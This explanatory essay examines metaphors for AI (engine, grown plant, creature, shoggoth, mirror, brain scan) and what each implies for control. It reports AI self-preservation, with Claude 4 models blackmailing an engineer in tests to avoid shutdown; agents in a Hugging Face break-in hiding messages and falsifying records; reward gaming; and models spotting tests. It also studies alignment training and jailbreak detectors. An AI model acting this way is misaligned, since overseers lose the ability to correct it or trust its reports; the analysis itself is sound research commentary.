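Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models from 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing are still allowed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that Claude may end an extreme conversation in some of the company's products.

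Anthropic's case is that nobody knows whether a model has interests that matter, and a ban on pointless cruelty might prevent a wrong while burdening users very little. One can accept this argument without believing that Claude is conscious. The company does not present consideration for the model as a substitute for control, since the same policy update added controls on using Claude to take physical actions autonomously.

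Suleyman had set out the opposing case on 16 September, three weeks before the ban. According to *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026), he said he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely but objected to how the company trains Claude. In his essay, he describes AI systems as "sequence completion engines, internally hollow", so the two sides differ in their metaphors as well as their policies.

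Anthropic trains Claude on a text that calls its moral status uncertain, and Claude then produces similar statements about itself. Suleyman argues that these statements are evidence only of what the company put into the training. He is right, and the same is true of denials from a model trained to deny having feelings. He also thinks that consciousness probably depends on living tissue, though he accepts that the science is not settled.

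His argument about control has several steps:

1. A company trains a model on text suggesting that it may be conscious and that people may owe it care.
2. The model comes to behave like a being with rights.
3. When people try to restrict it, retrain it or switch it off, it treats this as an injury and resists.
4. If it is more capable than they are, they may be unable to overcome its resistance.

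After the ban, Suleyman repeated the argument in a podcast interview, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported on 1 December. He called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" and said that telling a model in training about its welfare would make it "extremely difficult to control". Asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar, he replied, "No. Not while I'm around." He also noted that Anthropic tells Claude it may act as a conscientious objector, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

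Most of this is an objection to the training, but the ban applies to customers, and suspending an abusive user's account doesn't change Claude's weights. Letting Claude end a conversation gives the model something to decide, but it takes that power from the user, and the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse work it judges seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but tells it not to resist being shut down or retrained. The disagreement is over whether a model can learn to refuse such work without becoming more likely to resist shutdown or retraining.

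Suleyman's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. By his account, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a hidden message board and falsified records to cover their tracks. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". He asks readers to imagine that such agents also believed their makers had imprisoned them. But these were OpenAI's agents, and he says they were only pursuing a high score. The incident shows that agents can get out of control without a grievance, and even while accepting their own end, but not how much worse a grievance would make things.

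Some evidence comes from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study by researchers in a programme that Anthropic runs. They placed five models in seven settings where they dealt with other models, and measured how often the models acted as if the others' welfare mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, for instance by supporting an agent that expressed distress, and it favoured models of its own family. The researchers warn that such regard could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other.

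That gives some support to the early steps of Suleyman's argument, since the model that showed the most regard for welfare came from the company that trains its model on the subject. But Kimi K3, from another developer, came second, and the study did not test what caused the difference or whether it made any model harder to correct. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model, with the passages on welfare in only one copy's data, and comparing how the two respond to correction and shutdown.

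The experiments that retrained models on insecure code show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. This gives Suleyman another reason for concern, but it also counts against overconfidence on his side, because a developer who trains a model to insist that it is hollow can't be sure what else the model will learn.

The brain comparison affects what control people think they are entitled to, as well as how much they think they have. The Irish Times' *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* (2026) asks whether a company that owned conscious models would be "a kind of benevolent slave owner". The Institute for Law & AI lists both "moral patient" and "slave" among its analogies for AI. If a model were literally a moral patient, people would have to justify switching it off or rewriting its values, even if they could do so easily. Better training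 would not remove that need, which does not arise with an engine.

### "Grown, not built"

Amodei credits a newer comparison to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks and often says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In Amodei's version, developing a model is like growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. A gardener chooses the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not the position of each leaf. Similarly, a developer chooses the network's general design, the kind of data and the training method, and the detailed mechanism emerges from them.

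Describing a neural network as grown accurately corrects the engine comparison, because no programmer specifies a chatbot's answers line by line. It also leaves a role for people, since gardeners tend what grows in a garden.

The "grown" metaphor understates how much developers intervene. A gardener can't regrow the same seedling a thousand times or adjust each of its cells, but developers can repeat training, and the training procedure adjusts every weight according to a measured error. "Grown" can also make developers' choices sound like natural events outside their control. A company selects its data and rewards, and saying that the model "grew that way" is a poor excuse for choosing them badly.

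Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In an early chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted" and the rest of the book, they argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself, and that a superhuman AI made this way would very probably kill everyone. They want governments to stop anyone from building one.

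The step from "nobody specified its behaviour line by line" to "nobody can control it" needs more premises:

1. The system will behave in ways that its developers did not intend and could not predict.
2. Some of that behaviour will be seriously harmful.
3. Tests and monitoring will not reveal the problem in time.
4. When people do find out, they will be unable to correct or stop the system.

There is good evidence for the first premise, including the boat and the insecure code. The Hugging Face break-in supports the second, at least for moderate harm. The third is partly true already, because some models can tell a test from real use. The fourth holds for published weights, but not for today's models that run only on a company's own servers. The main dispute is whether companies could still stop much more capable systems.

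Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these premises, supporting the first with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Selection had produced creatures that wanted something related to its "target" but different from it, and the difference showed only once those creatures could invent new things. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. For the fourth premise, they argue that a superhuman system would anticipate attempts to correct it, and that people would not get a second try.

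The comparison with evolution is incomplete, though, because natural selection has no foresight, while developers can inspect an unfinished system and change their method after a bad result. Yudkowsky and Soares think this helps only while the system is too weak to evade its developers' control. Amodei starts from the same comparison but reaches a different conclusion. He writes that people understand, and sometimes control, things like economies and the development of the human brain in principle but not in detail. He considers ignorance of the details a serious danger and wants to reduce it with research.

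### Creatures and shoggoths

Clark describes AI as a creature, whereas Amodei compares it to a plant. In a speech in Berkeley in October 2025, Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But when people turn the light on AI, he said, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said that people who believe AI is just a tool are guaranteed to lose.

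The creature metaphor suggests that AI is alive and watching, has intentions, and may attack. But when Clark was asked afterwards whether his view depended on AI being sentient, he said it did not. He is frightened because something very complicated is going on inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. That is a claim about what people understand, and it would be just as true of a complicated machine.

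He spoke of finding a way to tame AI and did not say that it was beyond control. He called himself optimistic, though not certain, about getting it to work with people. He proposed that the public force companies to share what they know about jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, heard the message differently and accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it.

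The most alien of these images is the shoggoth, from a 1936 novella by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. Shoggoths are shapeless creatures that an ancient race made to do its heavy labour. Their masters controlled them by hypnotic suggestion until the shoggoths developed minds of their own and rebelled. In late 2022 a Twitter user drew a language model as a shoggoth, then drew it again beside the first, holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the model after pre-training, and the mask for the post-training that makes it polite. The drawing became a popular joke among AI researchers.

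The joke is partly accurate. Most of a model's capabilities come from pre-training, and a small amount of harmful training can undo the good behaviour that developers add afterwards. A model's politeness is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after someone tampers with it.

The mask metaphor also implies that there is a true face underneath, which is harder to defend. A model fresh from pre-training can continue a sermon, a recipe or a murderer's confession, depending on the text it is given, and there is no obvious reason to call the murderer its true self. OpenAI's researchers also largely repaired a misaligned model with a little more training, which counts against the metaphor's suggestion that what lies underneath never changes. If a small amount of training can either remove good behaviour or restore it, neither state is more genuine.

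### Farm animals and crops

For thousands of years, farmers have grown things they did not understand, so farming offers a test of whether "grown" implies "uncontrollable". About 9,000 years ago, people in Mexico began turning a wild grass with a few hard seeds into maize. They did not know what genes were, but they kept seed from the plants they liked and sowed it again. Selective breeding is more like AI development than natural selection is, because someone chooses the goal and looks at the results.

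Breeders can even predict the outcome without knowing the mechanism. They use a simple equation:

change in the next generation = heritability × how far the chosen parents exceed the average

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring reliably inherit. Suppose the sheep in a flock give 4 kilograms of wool each on average, and the farmer breeds only from sheep that average 5. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3 kilograms. The farmer can predict this without knowing how a sheep makes wool, but the prediction is an average, and any particular lamb may grow less. Similarly, a developer who measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests may not be able to predict whether it will refuse a particular one, and for some uses even one bad answer is unacceptable.

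Breeders can direct behaviour as well. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes in Siberia, choosing only the ones that were calmest around people. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the friendliest class, which sought out human company, and by the twentieth, 35% were. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears or white patches. Belyaev's team saw these as side effects of selecting for tameness, although later research found that the first foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where some foxes already had white patches. Selective breeding has had clearer and worse side effects in other animals, such as breathing problems in dogs bred for flat faces.

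Control over grown things can also fail on a large scale. By 1970 about 85% of US maize had a trait that seed companies had bred into it to avoid removing tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed around 15% of the national crop. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than those plants, so a request that defeats the controls on one copy will probably work on all of them. Seed companies recovered by going back to maize without the trait, which they could do because farmers bought new seed each year.

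Brazilian beekeepers had no such control over their bees. In 1957, 26 swarms with African queens escaped from an apiary where a geneticist was trying to breed better honey producers for the tropics. Their aggressive descendants spread through South and Central America and reached Texas in 1990. Nobody could recall them, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. The maize was easier to control than the bees because people held its next generation, not because they understood it better.

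So people can set the behaviour of grown things, predict it on average and often correct it, all without understanding how those things work. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that no farmer has ever bred an animal cleverer than the farmer. But that argument is about intelligence and would apply equally to a superhuman program that engineers had written by hand, so the fact that neural networks are grown does not support it.

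The farm comparison also has a weakness, because it depends on breeders being able to trust what they see. Belyaev's team judged each fox by how it behaved when a person approached and tried to touch it. A fox that recognised the test and was calm only during it would have passed, and the team would have bred from it.

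## The mirror and the echo

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, argues that systems such as ChatGPT reflect patterns from human-made data, so the mind that users seem to meet is their own. People who call a neural network a brain, a creature or a shoggoth assume instead that there is something inside it, though they disagree about what. If Vallor is right, people control AI mainly by changing what they give it to reflect, and inspectors who look inside will find only the mechanism that produces the reflection.

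### Glass, light and image

In the lecture *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares the learning algorithm to a mirror's glass, data to light, and the answer a user gets to the image. An ordinary mirror stays the same whatever it reflects, so to represent training, Vallor asks the audience to imagine glass that light polishes, which reflects better the more light falls on it.

In Vallor's view, a model that reflects human thought does not itself think, even when its answer is right, just as a reflected flame does not burn. She gave New Humanist (2024) an example based on a well-known puzzle, in which a traveller must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without letting one eat another. When researchers asked models how to take just a goat across, the models proposed a series of pointless crossings, reproducing the pattern of the original puzzle where it did not apply.

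Vallor also argues that these "AI mirrors point backward in time", because all their data comes from the past. Chatbots vary their answers by choosing partly at random, but she says this only draws on a wider spread of old patterns.

She still thinks AI can cause harm. Her lecture shows an image generator that pictured chief executives as men, and she warns that institutions are handing decisions about jobs, medical care and prison to AI. She says "AI is not the problem" because the people who run those institutions hold the power. She limits the metaphor to systems trained on large amounts of human-made data, and recommends it as imperfect but safer than comparing AI to a mind.

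### Parrots, blurry pictures and libraries

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a similar point when they called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase describes a model that strings words together according to how they tend to combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean.

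In *The New Yorker* in February 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is a picture file that saves space by discarding detail, and the computer fills the gaps with a plausible guess. Chiang described a photocopier that compressed a building plan in a similar way. It stored one label for three rooms of different sizes, so the copy gave all three the same area. The wrong numbers were still easy to read, much as a chatbot's mistakes can still sound confident.

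A rough calculation shows how much a model has to discard. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token takes up about 4 bytes of text and a weight takes up 2:

text: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 trillion bytes

weights: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 billion bytes

60 trillion ÷ 16 billion = 3,750

The weights take up less than a three-thousandth of the space that the training text does, so they can't contain a copy of most of it. But Chiang recognized that the most efficient way to compress a huge list of sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and discard the list. He took the mistakes that models then made with large numbers as a sign that they hadn't learned those rules. By his own test, a model that reliably gets new sums right has more than a blurry copy of the sums it was trained on.

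Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models to institutions. They argue that a large model is primarily a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than an intelligent agent. Pixel Envy's *Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* quotes their list of precedents, which includes writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Their co-author Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". A newer statement of the argument, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

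Comparing a model to a market or a bureaucracy is less reassuring about control than it may sound. Nobody thinks a market has a mind, yet markets crash when nobody wants them to, and a bureaucracy can produce a result that none of its officials intended. Societies manage both with laws, audits and courts. Someone who accepts the comparison has a reason to stop worrying about what a model wants, but should still worry about what it might do.

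### What lies between the data and the answer

If a neural network is a mirror, the people who produced its data determine its behaviour, and anyone who dislikes the result should change the data or the society that produced it. The network itself would have no character to correct and nothing worth inspecting. This metaphor explains how a system can discriminate without any programmer intending it to, which the engine metaphor explains poorly.

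But developers make choices between the data and the answer. Suppose a model must complete "The chief executive said that ..." with "he" or "she", and its training has given "he" a probability of 0.7. Developers can adjust a setting called temperature, T, which changes the odds before the program picks a word:

new probability of "he" = 0.7^(1/T) ÷ (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

The program writes "he" 70% of the time at T = 1, about 84% at T = 0.5 and about 60% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the figure approaches 100%. The bias changes with T even though the data, society and even the weights stay the same.

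A more serious example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019. The developers had trained it to predict each patient's cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores and they missed out on help. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the bias by 84%. The unequal spending came from society, but the developers had chosen to treat spending as a measure of illness, and they could change that choice much faster than society could change the spending.

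*Funhouse Mirror or Echo Chamber?* (Roe, Furze and Perkins, 2024) recommends the distorting mirror as a metaphor for teaching students about AI, but notes that the metaphor does not capture the processes that cause the distortion. A student who learns only that AI distorts might not think to ask what the developers trained the system to predict.

### How "echo" and "amplify" fared with the public

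The FrameWorks Institute, which tests metaphors for social campaigns, has tested two sound-based metaphors similar to the mirror. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute also held 100 short interviews, half in December 2022 and half in August 2024, and six group discussions with a total of 36 people.

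People in the surveys read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions. The "echo" message made its case in four steps:

1. AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data, and it lacks human awareness or consciousness.
2. Humans are therefore "crucial to AI" and involved at every stage.
3. "We live in a biased society", and its biases "are often echoed in AI results".
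4. AI can't recognise this, so it causes harm that "reverberates through our society".

The "amplify" message was almost identical, except that the biases "are often amplified in AI results" and AI increases harm. Another version of each message replaced the biased society with an unbalanced one, where "the powerful have lots of control" and AI "echoes the interests of people in positions of power".

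FrameWorks compared the answers with those of a control group and reported the differences as percentages:

| Message | Belief measured | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| Echo with social power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% |

The echo message alone made no reliable difference. The amplify message, which added social power, reliably reduced belief that AI is unbiased. Its effect on belief in harm was marginal by the institute's standard, meaning a gap that large would arise by chance 5% to 10% of the time if the message had no effect.

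These figures are weak evidence about metaphor, because the control group read nothing. People who read an echo message also read that society is biased and that AI causes real harm, and were then asked whether biased AI causes harm. A fair test would give another group the same claims in plain words. The closest the study comes is a message built on the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", which mostly explains that biased data gives biased results. Its two versions reduced belief that AI is unbiased by about 3%, not much less than "amplify" did. Both echo messages contain the word "echo", so the gap between them can't come from that word and probably comes from the added claim about power.

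False positives are a bigger problem than the table suggests. The third survey tested 14 messages. If FrameWorks compared each with the control group on eight measures, it made 112 comparisons, and about five or six would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no message worked. FrameWorks mentions no correction for this. It also published only the figures that support its recommendations, so readers can't tell whether hearing about echoes changed anyone's support for a law.

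A message can also be persuasive but factually wrong. In one group discussion, FrameWorks used a health insurance example in which low spending marks a patient as high-risk, the reverse of what Obermeyer's team found.

### Reassurance from "not conscious"

FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI finds patterns in data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In the interviews and discussions, some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. After reading the statement, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

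This suited the institute, which wanted people to discuss discrimination in policing and welfare instead of a robot uprising. But it was also concerned that people who hear that AI is not conscious may decide it must be objective. FrameWorks therefore advises also explaining how people are involved and how data can be biased. In the surveys, messages about the people behind AI produced a 4% to 6% drop in the belief that AI doesn't need humans.

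The statement about consciousness may well be true, but it does not support the participants' conclusion. OpenAI's racing boat and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of control for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Finding out whether humans can control a system requires checking whether they can predict, correct and stop it. The participants had learned nothing about any of this, so what they said in 2022 to 2024 is evidence about public opinion, not about AI.

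The interviews show that people strongly link consciousness with loss of control. A speaker can use that link to calm or frighten an audience without saying anything about safeguards.

### Training on stories about AI

If a model mirrors its training data, changing the text about AI in that data should change how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data that differed only in its text about AI. For one model, they removed most documents that mentioned AI. For two others, they added millions of invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

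The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the current model. They had written the added documents around one set of scenarios and kept the other set back.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
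|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence for the mirror metaphor. It also suggests that removing bad examples has less effect than adding good ones, perhaps because the good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. Much of the difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

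One result fits less well. After the same post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than doing a job.

Anthropic found something similar in its commercial Claude 4 models. In tests with invented scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to expectations about AI that the models picked up in pre-training, most likely from science fiction. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

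*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which documents stating that language models cheat to earn rewards made a model cheat more, and documents stating the opposite made it cheat less. So the stories people tell about AI can affect the systems as well as public opinion, since an article that describes AI as a scheming monster may become a very small part of a later model's training data.

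### A few examples against millions of words

The mirror metaphor is less useful for predicting what happens when developers train a model further. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat Tice and colleagues' work on a stronger model. The company trained one copy on 230,000 of the earlier study's documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, then trained both to reason through math and coding problems. It trained a third copy without the documents.

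On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the copies still differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly. On some tests, the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour behaved best. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made questions of good and bad conduct more prominent and so helped the later training, but it has no firm explanation.

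Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested early training against late training. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that the dispatcher should follow regardless of the consequences. They then trained it on 8,192 sample assignments in which the crew that the charter required was also the most profitable choice. When the charter later required a crew that was not the most profitable, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

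The researchers repeated the process but changed 164 of the sample assignments, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and expressed support for it about as often as before, so an auditor who asked both models about their principles would have found almost no difference between them.

The experiment was limited to a simple invented task, mostly with one training run per condition, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better methods. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect of early documents when later training did not contradict them. Two models given different early documents and then identical later training adopted different values. Together, the studies suggest that early text matters most where later training is ambiguous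 or absent, which is also how Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail.

Later training can also improve behaviour well beyond its own examples. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

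Vallor could fairly reply that the 164 assignments are data too, so the model still mirrors its data. But if "data" covers everything developers do to a model, the metaphor no longer implies that the behaviour comes from society. Although society wrote most of the web, a small team at one company can write 164 examples in an afternoon, so questions about who controls the model should start with that team.

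The dispatcher experiment also counts against the idea that there is nothing behind the surface. The two models looked alike in conversation but behaved differently at work, so the difference had to lie in their weights. That gave researchers a reason to examine the weights, though they might not have been able to find the difference there.

### The Riemann proof

In the lecture, Vallor says that AI mirrors "can only mirror the shapes of the thoughts we've already had". Mathematics offers an unusually clear test of this claim, because an AI can't copy a proof that nobody has written.

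Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain formulas can be run backwards. Anthropic also asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude did not settle it, but in August it produced a new result about the function behind the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

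*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge then released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years, so no book or website in the training data contained a proof.

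Alpöge guided the approach, but in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The model had also trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so a defender of the mirror metaphor could say that it recombined old patterns of reasoning. It probably did, as human mathematicians do too. But if the metaphor allows for results that nobody has thought of before, it no longer supports the claim that AI can show people only the past. Training by reward helps explain how a model can reach such results, because when a computer can check an answer, developers can reward the model for solutions that no person ever wrote down.

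The proof matters for predicting what a model might do, though it does not show that Claude is conscious or that a system that proves theorems would be hard to switch off. If a model could only reflect its data, developers could learn the limits of what it might do by searching that data, and could keep it from dangerous knowledge by deleting the relevant pages. Deletion has some effect, since Tice and colleagues cite work in which thorough filtering left a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. But it is a weaker safeguard for a model that can work out what the missing pages said.

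## The microscope, the brain scan and the lie detector

Interpretability researchers use metaphors for their own work too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei writes that Anthropic and the wider field have spent years trying to create something like a highly precise MRI scanner for AI models. The long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning the patient, treating them and scanning again to see whether the treatment is working.

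Other researchers compare their tools to microscopes or try to build lie detectors. A microscope shows what is there, but the viewer has to work out what it means. Doctors can find disease on a medical scan because they know what healthy tissue looks like. People expect a lie detector to reveal what a speaker intends. Much the same methods lie behind all three metaphors, but a minister who hears that a company has examined its model with one of these instruments might expect anything from an interesting picture to an assurance that nothing is wrong, depending on the metaphor.

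Amodei presents the scan as a goal that he would bet on reaching within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei opposes making such scans compulsory for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. ZME Science's *We don't know how AI works*, which took the comparison to a wider audience, calls the scan a "moonshot goal".

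### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods start from a network's activations, the values its units produce while it processes an input. At any one point in a large model, the activations form a list of thousands of numbers.

Researchers first tried to interpret the units one at a time, but many units responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, as Anthropic (2023) explains. One unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a particular pattern of values across many units, called a direction.

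A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these patterns. It rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of a few learned directions:

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The d's are the directions, of which there may be millions, and b is a constant. The f's measure how strongly each direction is present, and most of them are zero for any given activation. Researchers call the directions features, and name each one by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

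loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance penalises inaccuracy. The other term, the L1 penalty, discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero, it can rebuild the activation exactly, either as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single direction. If that direction is strongest in texts about bridges, researchers will label it "bridges".

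The penalty also distorts the answer a little. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the weight on that direction is 4.95, because shrinking it from 5 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the method to reduce problems that the penalty causes.

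Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean researchers have labelled only a small fraction of them.

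### Following an answer step by step

A list of features is like a list of parts, with nothing about how they work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. They compare their tools to a microscope, and their method has four main steps:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but does much of its work with 30 million features, many of which people can label.
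2. Run one prompt through it and record which features influence which others, with extra terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Remove the weak connections and group related features. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen the features in the diagram, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

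The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas, though the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

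The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are the successes. In one, on how Claude writes rhyming couplets, the team found features for a possible rhyme word active before the model began the line, but only in about half the poems.

The microscope is the most modest of the three metaphors, but it still makes the method sound more direct than it is. A biologist looking through a microscope sees the cell itself, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement model that imitates the original. The researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original model until they have tested it.

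Even a clear view inside a model can leave the cause of an answer unclear. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system, which gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered chocolate. Features representing the scoring system's biases contributed only weakly to the answer, less than a learned habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to vegetables. Someone trying to read the model's intention would find several causes acting in parallel.

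### Probes, and a fair comparison

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a probe, which is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph. One example is the program that Casper and colleagues proposed for detecting a user's politics inside a chatbot. A probe applies the junk-mail unit's calculation to the model's internal values, and researchers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. It can only detect what its makers have labelled, while the other two methods might reveal something nobody expected.

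In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were worth the extra effort. They built detectors for harmful requests to one of Google's open models, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's safety training. They trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, a detector built from a few of their features should work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

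Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes, which were almost perfect, including on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice accidental differences between its two sets of examples, such as requests that ended in a bracket, but the team still decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

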